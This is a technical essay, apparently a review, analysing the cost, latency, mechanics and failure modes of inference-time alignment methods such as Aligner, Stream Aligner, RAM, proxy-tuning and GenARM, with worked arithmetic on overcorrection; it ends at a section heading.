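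GPU hours also leave out the cost of collecting data, which may be much larger. Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators at an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour. People wrote at least 15,000 of the corrections. If each took ten minutes, which is only a guess, these corrections took 2,500 hours and cost about $21,000. Training on the finished data was probably cheap by comparison. MetaAligner-7B processed roughly 5,000 examples per GPU hour, and at that rate Aligner-7B's three passes over 50,000 triples would take about 30 GPU hours. A developer can avoid the annotation by using an existing preference dataset, but the same option is available for retraining.

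### Computation and time for each answer

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose that the draft and the correction are each 300 tokens long, and ignore the question. A 70B base model writes the draft with

2 × 70 billion × 300 = 42 trillion operations.

A 7B corrector reads the 300 tokens of the draft and writes 300 more:

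2 × 7 billion × 600 = 8.4 trillion operations.

The corrector therefore adds 20% to the computation. A 7B base model needs only 4.2 trillion operations for the draft, so the same corrector adds 200%. In general, the extra share is

(corrector size / base model size) × (draft length + correction length) / draft length.

Aligner's corrections of Llama2-70B-Chat were shorter than the drafts, and with those average lengths a 7B corrector would add 17%. Claude 2's drafts were short and their corrections much longer, so the last factor in the formula exceeds four. Long questions reduce the percentage increase because both models have to read them. With a 300-token question, the increase for the 70B model falls from 20% to 15%.

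Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward compute. If a base model uses 14 billion parameters per token, a 7B corrector adds 100% to the compute, whatever the base model's total size.

Time doesn't rise in proportion to computation. A model can read a whole draft in parallel, but it writes one token at a time, and the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each token. *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025) attributes the delay in ordinary text generation to these sequential, memory-limited steps. The table therefore estimates time from writing alone, assuming that the time per token is proportional to the model's size. It uses the same 300-token answers as before and 2 bytes of memory per parameter.

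| System | Trillions of operations | Writing time (70B alone = 100) | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B alone | 4.2 | 10 | 14 GB |
| 13B alone | 7.8 | 19 | 26 GB |
| 7B with 7B corrector | 12.6 | 20 | 28 GB |
| 13B with 13B corrector | 23.4 | 37 | 52 GB |
| 70B alone | 42.0 | 100 | 140 GB |
| 70B with 7B corrector | 50.4 | 110 | 154 GB |
| 70B revising its own draft | 126.0 | 200 | 140 GB |

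The time estimates agree with the little that Ji and colleagues report about speed. They found that Aligner took roughly as long as a Llama2-Chat model of the same size, so a 7B corrector about doubles the time for a 7B base model. They call the increase tolerable and suggest trying correctors as small as 0.5B. By the formula above, a 0.5B corrector would add 14% to the computation of a 7B model and 1.4% to that of a 70B model. MetaAligner-1.1B's results suggest it would also improve the answers less.

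### A larger model, or the same model again

Ji and colleagues propose a small model with a corrector as an alternative to a larger model when resources are limited, and say it gives shorter inference times. The earlier quality comparisons and the estimates in the table support only part of this. Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner-7B beat Llama2-13B-Chat on quality, but needs an estimated 62% more computation and slightly more time. Llama2-13B-Chat with Aligner-13B did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat, but needs an estimated 44% less computation and 63% less time. The second pair may still be worth using, since its weights fit on a single 80 GB GPU and the 70B model's do not.

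Yang and colleagues say that MetaAligner-7B outperforms Llama2-70B-Chat's revisions of its own drafts with a tenth of the inference computation. That figure is correct for the revision step, where a 7B model replaces a 70B one, but the 70B model has to write the draft in both cases. When the draft is included, using MetaAligner-7B takes about 40% of the computation and 55% of the time that self-revision takes.

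Even the 40% figure holds only if the 70B model rereads its draft from scratch. If the software has kept the model's internal results from writing the draft, self-revision takes 84 trillion operations instead of 126, and the corrector takes 60% as many. That is still a substantial saving, but self-revision needs no training and no second model in memory.

### The wait for the first word

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the user can start reading almost at once. A corrector reads the whole draft before it starts to write, so nothing can appear until the base model has finished. *Reuse or Generate?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 33B model on four consumer GPUs took about 86 seconds to write 1,024 tokens. At that speed, a 300-token draft would keep the user waiting for about 25 seconds. Faster hardware shortens the wait, but it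 still grows with the length of the draft. The delay matters much less when nobody is waiting for the answer, as when a company processes a batch of documents overnight.

This makes a 70B model with a 7B corrector feel slower than you would expect from the 10% in the table. Correcting each sentence or token as the base model writes it can shorten the wait but requires a different kind of corrector.

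The corrector's context, the text it can take into account, also has to hold both the draft and the correction. Ji and colleagues trained Aligner with a limit of 2,048 tokens. If the question and instructions take up 100 of them, the draft and the correction can be about 970 tokens each. Yang and colleagues used the same limit for their smallest corrector and 4,096 tokens for the larger two. Longer contexts take more memory while the model is writing, in addition to the memory for the corrector's weights. Yang and colleagues say the extra burden could prevent deployment on mobile devices.

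### When does the running cost exceed the saving?

A developer who can retrain the base model can estimate a break-even point:

number of answers = (cost of retraining − cost of training the corrector) / extra cost per answer.

Suppose that a 7B corrector, handling many requests at once, uses 0.3 seconds of GPU time per correction. This corresponds to about 1,000 tokens a second and is only an illustration. Compared with MORLHF, training MetaAligner-7B saves 1,892.3 − 242.7 = 1,649.6 GPU hours, or about 5.9 million seconds. The break-even point is then

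5.9 million / 0.3 ≈ 20 million answers.

A service that answers a million questions a day would reach it in 20 days. Compared with SFT, however, the corrector saves less than five GPU hours, which the same service would use up after about 56,000 answers, in less than an hour and a half.

Sharing one corrector among several base models raises the break-even point. With ten 7B base models, it saves about 2,230 GPU hours of training compared with SFT, enough to correct 27 million answers in total. A single 70B base model gives about the same result if training time grows in proportion to size, because retraining it takes ten times as many GPU hours as retraining a 7B model, while each correction takes the same compute as before. Correctors therefore save the most compute for large base models that their owners replace often and use relatively little.

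The break-even calculation assumes that both methods produce equally good answers. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, MetaAligner-7B's answers were better than the retrained models', and a developer might reasonably pay more for them. A developer can also train the base model on the corrections and then remove the corrector, which ends the running cost. The break-even point doesn't matter to a customer who can't retrain the base model. Their alternatives are self-revision and a better model, so those are the costs to compare.

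### Using the draft as a guess

When a corrector copies most of a draft, it normally generates the copied words one at a time, as slowly as new ones. Speculative decoding can avoid this. In its usual form, a small model guesses the next several tokens and a larger model checks them in one parallel pass, which takes much less time than generating them one at a time. A corrector already has a good guess in the draft, because the correction often continues with the same words.

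The software proposes a stretch of the draft as the continuation. The corrector calculates probabilities for every position in it, and the software accepts the tokens up to the first disagreement. The corrector then writes its own text from that point until its last few tokens match a later place in the draft, and the software proposes the words that follow.

This need not change what the corrector writes. *AdaPLD* (2026) gives the standard rule, which accepts a guessed token with probability

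min(1, p / q),

where p is the checking model's probability for the token and q is the guesser's. When the guess comes straight from the draft, q is 1, so the software accepts the token with probability p. Suppose the corrector gives the draft's next word a probability of 0.9. The software accepts it 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, it picks from the remaining words in proportion to their probabilities. A word with probability 0.06 gets chosen in 60% of those cases, or 6% overall, exactly as often as without the guess.

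The speed depends on how much of the draft survives. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), which trains models to repair code with small edits, gives the number of tokens per second as proportional to

(1 − (1 − D)^(K+1)) / D,

where K is the number of guessed tokens per pass and D is the edit cost, roughly the share of the text that changes. With ten guessed tokens, the formula gives 6.9 tokens per pass if 10% of the text changes, 2.0 if half changes and 1.1 if 90% changes. It treats changes as scattered at random, so it understates the benefit when they are bunched together.

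Aligner's corrections vary widely in how much of the draft they keep. In the social security number example, about 55 of the correction's 93 words came from the draft, in two unbroken runs, so speculative decoding could produce it in less than half the usual number of steps. In the angry parent example, the corrector replaced almost the whole draft, so speculative decoding would save hardly any steps.

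The measured speeds come from editing code, where changes tend to be local. Wang and colleagues use the original code as the guess and switch to a small model for the new parts. On two sets of Python editing tasks, their method was up to 10.4 and 13.1 times as fast as writing token by token. For comparison, they report that ordinary speculative decoding cuts the 86 seconds mentioned earlier to between 30 and 40. To reach their best figures, they also trained the small model specifically on edits and relaxed the check where the large model was unsure, accepting any of its top few choices. The output can therefore differ from what the large model would have written, although they report that the quality of the edits held up or improved.

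Speculative decoding would probably help less with correcting prose than with editing code, because a corrector often rephrases sentences that could have stayed the same. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report testing it with their correctors.

In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), the model writes an editing program that specifies which parts of the input to copy and what new text to insert. Software then copies those parts without checking each token. An existing corrector would need new training to use this method because the task is different, but the method would remove the risk of copying errors within passages the corrector decides to keep.

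None of these methods reduces the arithmetic much when the corrector still has to check every token. They save time by using processing power that would otherwise sit idle while the hardware fetches weights, so they help less on a busy server that already handles many requests together. The benefit also depends on the relative sizes of the two models. With a 7B base model and a 7B corrector, writing the correction takes half the total time, so doubling the corrector's speed cuts the total by a quarter. With a 70B base model and the same corrector, the correction takes about a tenth of the total, and the draft would still have to finish first even if the correction were instant.

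## Can an answer be corrected while it is being written?

Waiting for a finished draft delays the reader, and the base model cannot use the correction as it writes. An arithmetic slip in the second line of a worked solution carries through to the end, so a whole-answer corrector has to redo everything after the slip. If the software fixes the slip immediately, the base model can continue from the right number, using knowledge that a small corrector may lack.

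### One sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* describes a corrector that steps in after each sentence. Its training examples have four parts: a question q, the answer so far p (the prefix), the base model's next sentence s, and a better version of that sentence s′. The loss is Aligner's with the prefix added:

−log μ(s′ | s, q, p).

The team built one dataset from about 22,500 HH-RLHF prompts and another from 3,504 questions in the three easiest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Alpaca-7B and several Llama chat models wrote the original sentences. GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat revised them, with instructions to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones. The correctors start from Gemma-1.1-2B and Llama3-8B.

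One of the training examples asks for the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. When the system answers such a question, the loop runs like this:

1. The base model writes that it will convert the number to base 10. The corrector copies the sentence.
2. The base model writes out the sum 1·12³ + 5·12² + 3·12 + 1 and gives the total as 2,989.
3. The corrector rewrites the sentence with every term worked out: 1,728 + 720 + 36 + 1 = 2,485.
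4. The software adds the corrected sentence to the prefix, and the base model goes on to divide 2,485 by 8.
5. The loop stops when the corrector returns an empty sentence or the answer reaches its length limit.

Both 2,989 and 2,485 leave a remainder of 5, so this mistake would not have changed the final answer. The team's maths test is scored only on final answers, so the correction would have earned no credit.

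The method doesn't need access to the base model's weights or probabilities, but the base model must be able to continue a partial answer it is given, which some APIs don't allow. The method can also be expensive over an API, because each sentence requires a new request containing the whole prefix. For an answer of 15 sentences with 20 tokens each, the base model would reread a total of 2,100 tokens of the answer and read the question 15 times, unless the provider stores the model's earlier calculations.

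### How many sentences to correct

The abstract reports that a 2B corrector improved Llama2-70B-Chat's answers by up to 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. Both figures are net win rates after seven rounds of the loop, and the results are very different with other numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63.2% | −29.2% |
| 3 | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 4 | +73.4% | −23.1% |
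| 7 | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +22.2% |
| Aligner, whole answer | +21.3% | +7.2% |

Helpfulness peaks at round three and is below Aligner's by round ten, which the paper attributes to answers becoming too wordy. It attributes low helpfulness scores in the first rounds to short outputs, so the number of rounds also seems to determine the length of the answer. The judge is instructed to watch for verbose and redundant answers, so some of the early lead over Llama2-70B-Chat, whose answers are long, may be due to shorter answers.

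The harmlessness scores are too erratic to reveal much about any one round. Many of the scores, including those for a variant of the loop, match simple fractions such as 1/3, 5/11 and 2/9. That would be odd for a test of 700 questions, so some may be based on only a few dozen comparisons. A user can't try ten stopping points and keep the best one, so the loop needs a good rule for when to stop, but the paper doesn't test one.

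Results on mathematics are steadier, and accuracy rises with the number of rounds. On 700 test questions, the 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points, or about 25 questions. A 70B corrector did only slightly better: its gain was 3.6 points after 15 rounds and reached 4.1 within the next five. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, an 8B corrector added 11.3 points, and a 2B corrector added 6.1 in nearly half the time. Retraining Llama3-8B-Instruct itself on the same prompts lowered its accuracy by 0.5 points with SFT and raised it by 0.3 with DPO.

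With Llama3-70B-Instruct as the base model, the 2B Stream Aligner did about as well on mathematics as a 70B Aligner. This is the best evidence for correcting early. The corrector only has to fix one step, and a much stronger model writes the rest of the answer.

The team also tried a variant in which Stream Aligner finishes the answer itself after the chosen number of rounds. On mathematics, this variant beat the unaided base model after a single round, while the ordinary loop needed several. The team suspects that a few key steps decide whether a solution succeeds. Part of the explanation may be simpler, since a solution that stops after two sentences rarely contains an answer.

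Stream Aligner produced its first token in a tenth of the time Aligner took, and its time per token was 0.80 times Aligner's. However, its corrector checks each sentence before the next one is written, so if the fifth sentence shows that the approach in the second was hopeless, the user has already read the second.

### RAM: reweighting what the base model would write

A base model already gives good answers some probability, so another way to improve it is to make those answers come up more often. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* does this with its Residual Alignment Model, or RAM. Like the base model, RAM's small module reads the question and the answer so far, not a complete draft.

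Let P_M(y | x) be the base model's probability of answering question x with y, and P_S(y | x) the probability that developers would like this answer to have. Then

P_S(y | x) = P_M(y | x) × [P_S(y | x) / P_M(y | x)].

The ratio in brackets is an importance weight. Statisticians use such weights to make samples from one distribution stand in for samples from another. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1, so they too form a probability distribution, and a small language model Q can learn to approximate it. The combined system is

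P(y | x) = P_M(y | x) × Q(y | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of P_M × Q over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only three possible answers:

| Answer | Base model | Wanted | Weight | Q | Base × Q | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.462 | 0.138 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.462 | 0.046 | 0.20 |

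Q gives B and C the same probability, although B should come up three times as often as C. The base model already has that ratio right, so Q only has to learn that A is too common.

### Training the module apart from the base model

Ordinary fine-tuning of the combined system would minimise

−log P(y | x) = −log P_M(y | x) − log Q(y | x) + log Z(x)

over a set of good answers. The first term depends only on the frozen base model. The last is hard to calculate, because Z(x) is the average of Q over everything the base model might write. The paper replaces it with the average of log Q over sampled answers and adds a factor α between 0 and 1:

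loss = −(average of log Q over good answers) + α × (average of log Q over the base model's answers).

Training therefore makes the good answers more probable under Q and the base model's usual answers less probable. The base model generates its answers once, before training begins. With preference pairs, it doesn't need to generate any for training, because the rejected answers are used instead.

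The replacement for log Z(x) is never larger than the original, so with α = 1 the loss is a lower bound on the true loss. Unlike Aligner's upper bound, this bound doesn't limit how large the true loss can be.

In practice the second term seems to have very little effect. The results barely changed as α went from 0.00001 to 0.1, and at 0.00001 the loss is almost identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. But fine-tuning alone teaches Q the wanted probabilities instead of the weights. In the example, Q would then be 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, and the combined system would give answer A with probability 0.375, nearly twice what the developers wanted. So RAM probably works more as a compromise between a large model and a small, better-behaved one than as a precise correction.

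### Choosing each token

Reweighting whole answers would require the base model to write many of them. RAM therefore reweights one token at a time:

1. Propose: the base model samples several candidates for the next token.
2. Align: the module gives each candidate a weight, proportional to its own probability for that token.
3. Reduce: the software picks one candidate at random in proportion to the weights, and both models continue from it.

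The paper claims that this produces the same answers, with the same probabilities, as the formula for whole answers. But the scaling factor at each step depends on the words already written, and the proof does not account for this. Suppose the base model and the module both give the opening words "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5, and each opening has two possible endings. After "Yes", both give 0.9 to the same ending. After "No", they give 0.9 to opposite endings. The products of their probabilities then add up to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after "Yes", but only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after "No". Under the whole-answer formula, 82% of answers therefore begin with "Yes", but token by token only 50% do, because the opening word is chosen without using the probabilities of the endings.

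RAM also has a safeguard against weak modules. At each token, the software measures the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities and ignores the module if it exceeds 0.1. This limit is strict. With two candidate tokens, the module can overturn the base model's preference only if the base model gives its favourite less than about 61%. The limit also applies when the two models agree on the favourite. If the base model gives it 0.6 and the module 0.9, the divergence is about 0.31, so the software ignores the module.

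The table shows length-controlled win rates against reference answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. The unaided models are Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning on good answers for the task. The small model used with Llama has 1 billion parameters, and the one used with Qwen has 3 billion.

| Task | Llama: alone / with Aligner / with RAM | Qwen: alone / with Aligner / with RAM |
|---|---|---|
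| General instructions | 8.6 / 2.8 / 10.6 | 17.5 / 9.3 / 17.9 |
| Summaries | 70.1 / 45.4 / 71.8 | 66.9 / 56.5 / 71.6 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6 / 50.5 / 61.1 | 61.5 / 60.4 / 64.8 |
| Harmlessness | 65.3 / 48.9 / 66.7 | 61.0 / 58.9 / 67.9 |

RAM improves every score, but mostly by a few points, and three of the four tasks have only 300 test questions. The paper's headline gain of 20.0% on general instructions is relative, and averages 1.3 points in absolute terms. The base models in that test had only brief fine-tuning and low starting scores. Modules of up to 8 billion parameters did only slightly better than small ones.

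Aligner's poor scores may be partly due to how the team trained it. The highest learning rate the team tried was 0.000001, one-twentieth of the rate Ji and colleagues used.

### Proxy-tuning: borrowing the effect of training

A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so adding two models' logits multiplies their probabilities, and subtracting one model's logits from the other's divides them. Most methods that steer a model token by token are based on this arithmetic.

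Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use three models: the large base model, a small model that someone has fine-tuned, and the same small model before fine-tuning. At every token they compute

logit = logit_base + α × (logit_tuned − logit_untuned),

with α normally set to 1. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the base model's figure by tuned/untuned and rescales.

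One of their examples is a question about who "really" caused the attacks of 11 September 2001. Suppose the base model gives a word that begins a conspiracy theory 0.6 and a truthful word 0.4. The small model gave them 0.7 and 0.3 before tuning, and 0.3 and 0.7 afterwards. The products are

0.6 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.26 and 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 0.93,

and after rescaling the truthful word has a probability of 78%.

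Dividing by the untuned model's probabilities keeps gaps in the small model's knowledge from affecting the result. Suppose the base model gives the right date of a battle a probability of 0.9, while the small model gives it 0.3 both before and after tuning. The ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 0.9. Multiplying by the tuned model's probabilities alone and renormalizing would lower it to 0.79.

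Liu and colleagues applied the difference between Llama2-7B-Chat and the untuned Llama2-7B to Llama2-70B.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school maths, accuracy | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
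| ToxiGen, toxic continuations | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 70B model, averaged over five measures, but only about half of the gap on maths. The tokens it promotes most on TruthfulQA are largely stylistic, such as those that begin "While some people may" and "There is no scientific". The large model added little for programming. Llama2-70B proxy-tuned with a 7B Python specialist solved 70.7% of one set of problems and 50.6% of another, while the specialist alone solved 68.9% and 53.6%.

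The factor α controls how strongly the small models steer. On TruthfulQA, answers became more truthful as α increased, but they were most informative at α = 0.4, probably because stronger steering also led to more refusals.

### What an API has to return

Liu and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-3.5, whose API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial answer. Because the method could not write answers longer than one token over this API, they tested it on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. On questions about recent news, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, using small models that scored only 28.4% and 37.2% on their own.

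A short list of probabilities may be enough to correct an answer while it is being written, if the base model can continue from a prefix. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) mixes two models using only the 16 largest logits from each, and gives a token missing from one list that list's smallest value. The researchers ran both models themselves.

The models normally also have to share a vocabulary, because the arithmetic compares their values for the same token. RAM has the same restriction, and even Llama 2 and Llama 3 have different vocabularies. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this restriction by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. This allowed a pair of 1B OLMo2 models to steer Llama-3.1-8B, and the steered model did better than both the unsteered Llama and the small tuned model.

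Steering adds computation at every token. Mixing the logits of two models of equal size doubles the time and memory, according to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024). If time per token is proportional to size and the models run one after another, steering a 70B model with two 7B models adds 20% to its time, about twice as much as a 7B corrector adds.

### Reward models that score partial answers

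Proxy-tuning needs a small model that someone has already tuned. A developer with preference pairs could use a reward model instead, but ordinary reward models are trained on complete answers, so their scores for unfinished ones are unreliable. Completing the answer for every candidate token and then scoring the results is very slow.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, solve this by making the reward model a language model. They define an answer's reward as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under that model, and train it to give the better answer in each pair the higher total. Every token then has a reward of its own. In one example, "respect" and "kind" receive high rewards in advice about dealing with people who disagree, and "ignore" and "cruel" receive low ones. The probability of the next token is proportional to

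p_base × p_reward^(1/β),

where a smaller β means stronger steering. This is RAM's product with an adjustable exponent, and it is just as short-sighted about where an opening leads.

With 7B models, GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens. Transfer-Q, which extends the answer for each of ten candidates before scoring it, took 130.5 seconds. GPT-4 judged GenARM's answers to be about as good as those of a model retrained with DPO, with GenARM winning 48% of comparisons and losing 45%. GenARM also used a 7B reward model to steer a 70B model, closing more than 70% of the gap to the 70B model's DPO version. With the 70B model, GenARM did better than choosing the best of 16 complete answers.

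For several objectives, Xu and colleagues train one reward model for each and give each its own exponent:

p_base × p_helpful^(α₁/β) × p_harmless^(α₂/β).

Users can set the α values for each answer, a numerical control that MetaAligner's list of objectives lacks. But every objective adds another model to run, and the separately trained models may conflict. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single reward model that takes the α values as an input. These values control a small matrix inside the added parameters, so users can change the rewards without retraining the model.

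Lin and colleagues used one 1.1B reward model to steer Llama2-7B-Chat on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Writing 512 tokens took 39 seconds, compared with 48 seconds for GenARM, which used three models. The saving is modest because the base model takes much of the time in both methods. On a measure of how closely the answers' scores followed the requested weights, their method scored 1.42, compared with 0.93 for GenARM.

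One of their test prompts asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. The system lists methods when all the weight is on helpfulness, recommends accurate claims and proper documents when the weights are equal, and refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness. Users can therefore control the system's behavior, but letting them set harmlessness to zero is dangerous. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) replaces the hand-set balance between reward and harm with one calculated from a safety constraint.

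Among later methods for handling several objectives, *UniARM* (2026) still uses a single reward model, while *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) keeps one for each objective and combines them using game theory. *LLMdoctor* (2026) trains a small "doctor" model on token-level rewards to guide a large, frozen "patient" model.

### Stepping in only at some tokens

Most tokens in an answer hardly need steering. Once a model has written "in accordance", the next word is almost certain to be "with", and a second model can only add computation or make the answer worse. The method in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) therefore steers only where the base model's probability is spread over many candidates. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave a better balance of quality and computation than steering all of them. The wide range suggests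 that the best share depends on the models and the objective.

But a given guide won't necessarily help when the base model is uncertain. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) describes a common rule: if the base model's most probable token falls below a threshold probability, use the guide's most probable token instead. In the paper's comparison across several pairs of models and tasks, guidance often performed worse than the base model alone. The related *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026), as its title suggests, takes the guide's own uncertainty into account.

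Methods that choose among the base model's proposals, including RAM, can't produce a good word that the base model never proposes. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) responds to this limit by inserting a few "nudging" tokens, chosen with the help of a reward model, and then letting the base model continue.

### Access, delay and size of edit

| Method | Needed from the base model | When the user can start reading | What it can change |
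|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner, MetaAligner | Finished text | After the whole draft | Anything, including the order and length of the answer |
| Stream Aligner | Text, and continuation from a supplied prefix | After the first corrected sentence | The latest sentence |
| RAM | Candidate tokens, continuation and a shared vocabulary; probabilities for its safeguard | Almost at once | The next token, among those proposed |
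| Proxy-tuning, GenARM, PARM | Token probabilities, continuation and usually a shared vocabulary | Almost at once | The next token |

At the speed Wang and colleagues measured for a 33B model, a 20-token sentence takes under two seconds to write and a 300-token draft takes about 25 seconds. Stream Aligner therefore removes most of the delay for a chat service, and steering every token would save only another second or two. The stronger reason to steer each token is control, since α, β and the objective weights can all change from one answer to the next.

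But anyone who can get full token probabilities from a model is probably running it on their own machines and could fine-tune it instead, so proxy-tuning and GenARM make most sense when the base model is too large to train. A whole-answer corrector is the only option in the table that works with an API that returns only finished text, and the only one that can delete a paragraph after reading the conclusion.

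## What happens when the draft or the correction is wrong?

A corrector can replace good answers as well as bad ones. When a question has a definite answer, the corrector can do one of four things: keep a correct draft, make a correct draft wrong, fix a wrong draft, or leave a wrong draft wrong. Making a correct draft wrong is the clearest form of overcorrection, a change that makes a good draft worse.

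### The break-even condition

Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues work out how these outcomes combine, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose that a share a of the drafts is right, and that the corrector spoils a share h of those and repairs a share f of the rest. Accuracy after correction is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f,

so it changes by

(1 − a)f − ah.

Correction therefore helps only if

f / h > a / (1 − a).

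For correction to raise overall accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 1.5 times the spoiling rate when 60% of drafts are right, and more than 19 times when 95% are right. The table shows the results on 1,000 questions for a corrector that repairs 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 4% of right ones, a ratio of 7.5.

| Outcome | 60% of drafts right | 95% of drafts right |
|---|---|---|
| Right draft kept | 576 | 912 |
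| Right draft spoiled | 24 | 38 |
| Wrong draft repaired | 120 | 15 |
| Wrong draft left wrong | 280 | 35 |
| Right after correction | 696 | 927 |

The same corrector increases the number of right answers by 96 for the weaker base model and reduces it by 23 for the stronger one. If f is the share of wrong answers it fixes and h is the share of right answers it makes wrong, it leaves accuracy unchanged when the base model's accuracy, a, equals f / (f + h), which is 88% here. If the software applied the corrector repeatedly and f and h stayed the same, accuracy would approach 88% for both models.

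The condition is probably harder to meet in practice, because the errors that remain in a better model's drafts are harder to repair, so f falls as a rises. The condition also counts every answer equally. If spoiling an answer does ten times as much harm as repairing one does good, as it might when the corrector deletes a warning from medical advice, the required ratio is ten times higher.

In an experiment by Welleck and colleagues, a corrector revised only GPT-3's wrong drafts and repaired 13% of them. If it had revised every draft, spoiling more than 22% of the right ones would have cancelled the gain.

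### The harms on record

Readers can seldom work out f and h from published scores. With Aligner-7B, GPT-4 improved by 1.89% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, which is a net gain of two or three problems. The corrector could have repaired three programs and spoiled none, or repaired 20 and spoiled 17. In the second case, chance alone would typically move the net result by about six problems. Ji and colleagues publish separate wins, ties and losses for their comparisons with larger models, but only net figures for corrections against drafts. Even separate counts would not be enough to calculate f and h, because a judge would probably record a tie whether the corrector copied a right answer or a wrong one.

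Six of Aligner's 231 main scores are negative, and three of those are for GPT-4's honesty on TruthfulQA: −0.5% with Aligner-2B, −1.2% with Aligner-7B and −0.2% with Aligner-13B. On 817 questions, these correspond to about four, ten and two more losses than wins, differences small enough to be due to chance. The three scores are weak evidence of harm, but they are also no evidence that Aligner made GPT-4 more truthful.

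TruthfulQA results can't support Ji and colleagues' conclusion that Aligner adds no extra hallucinations (invented facts). The score would barely change even if the corrector added false statements, as long as it removed just as many. The test also targets popular misconceptions, whereas a corrector that expands an answer may be more likely to invent a specific detail, such as a date or a helpline number.

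The other three negative scores are for helpfulness on HarmfulQA with Aligner-7B: −6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat, −5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and −1.0% for Vicuna-33B. The largest drop is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. Aligner-2B raised Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness on the same questions by 21.3% and Aligner-13B raised it by 6.3%, so if the loss is real, it is specific to Aligner-7B. Aligner-7B's corrections of Llama2-70B-Chat's answers were about a quarter shorter than the drafts, and some of what it cut may have been useful.

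Only one figure in MetaAligner's main results is negative. The 1.1B corrector lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's win rate for harmlessness by 3.83 points, while the 7B and 13B correctors raised it by 19 and 21. Yang and colleagues also report results for each of the nine tasks in their mental-health test, and 19 of those 297 figures are negative. The worst is for a task in which the model identifies what caused the depression or suicidal thoughts described in a Reddit post, using labels such as jobs, medication and relationships. On this task, the 1.1B corrector lowered Llama2-13B-Chat's win rate by 25.0 points and the 7B corrector lowered it by 12.3, while the 13B corrector raised it by 5.3. The small correctors may have had too little training data, since the researchers used only 1,200 questions for all nine tasks, or about 133 per task if divided evenly.

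Eight of the 19 losses are for one base model, MentaLLaMA-33B, which its developers had fine-tuned for mental-health analysis. Its overall gains were 4 to 11 points, compared with 32 to 47 for the 7B version of the same model. Yang and colleagues' claim that MetaAligner preserves the expertise of specialist models is only partly true for the largest specialist, although most of its losses are small enough to be due to chance.

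### A shelf and a dog

Aligner's published examples include a clearly faulty correction. In the conversation about the home-made shelf, Aligner-13B rewrote the end of Llama2-70B-Chat's draft, which had offered to help with any worries about stability. The correction assures the user that a shelf made of odd parts will be sturdy, though nothing in the conversation supports this. It ends with a sentence of more than 60 words about listening to people who don't yet know how to achieve what they want, and adds "(which is okay too)".

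A software setting may explain the rambling. Ji and colleagues list a frequency penalty of 1.2 for Aligner, a setting that normally lowers a token's logit by that amount for each time the answer has already used it. When the last sentence began, the correction had used four full stops and four instances of "and". The penalty would have cut each one's odds against an unused token by a factor of

e^(4 × 1.2) ≈ 122.

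This fits the rest of the sentence, which has an ampersand where "and" belongs and runs on for a long time. If this is the cause, changing the setting would fix the problem without retraining the corrector. A frequency penalty is in any case an odd choice for a model that should copy most of a good draft, because copying a long passage means repeating common words.

The loss is subtler in another example, where a user was angry that their dog had soiled the floor for the first time in ages. Llama2-70B-Chat's draft included a question about what might have changed and raised the possibility that the dog was sick. Aligner-7B's correction was much more sympathetic, but it described the cause as "not necessarily sickness" and suggested staying calm. A sudden change like this can be a reason to see a vet, and the draft came closer to that advice. The judge scored these conversations for empathy,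 so a correction could win while giving worse advice.

### How mistakes get through

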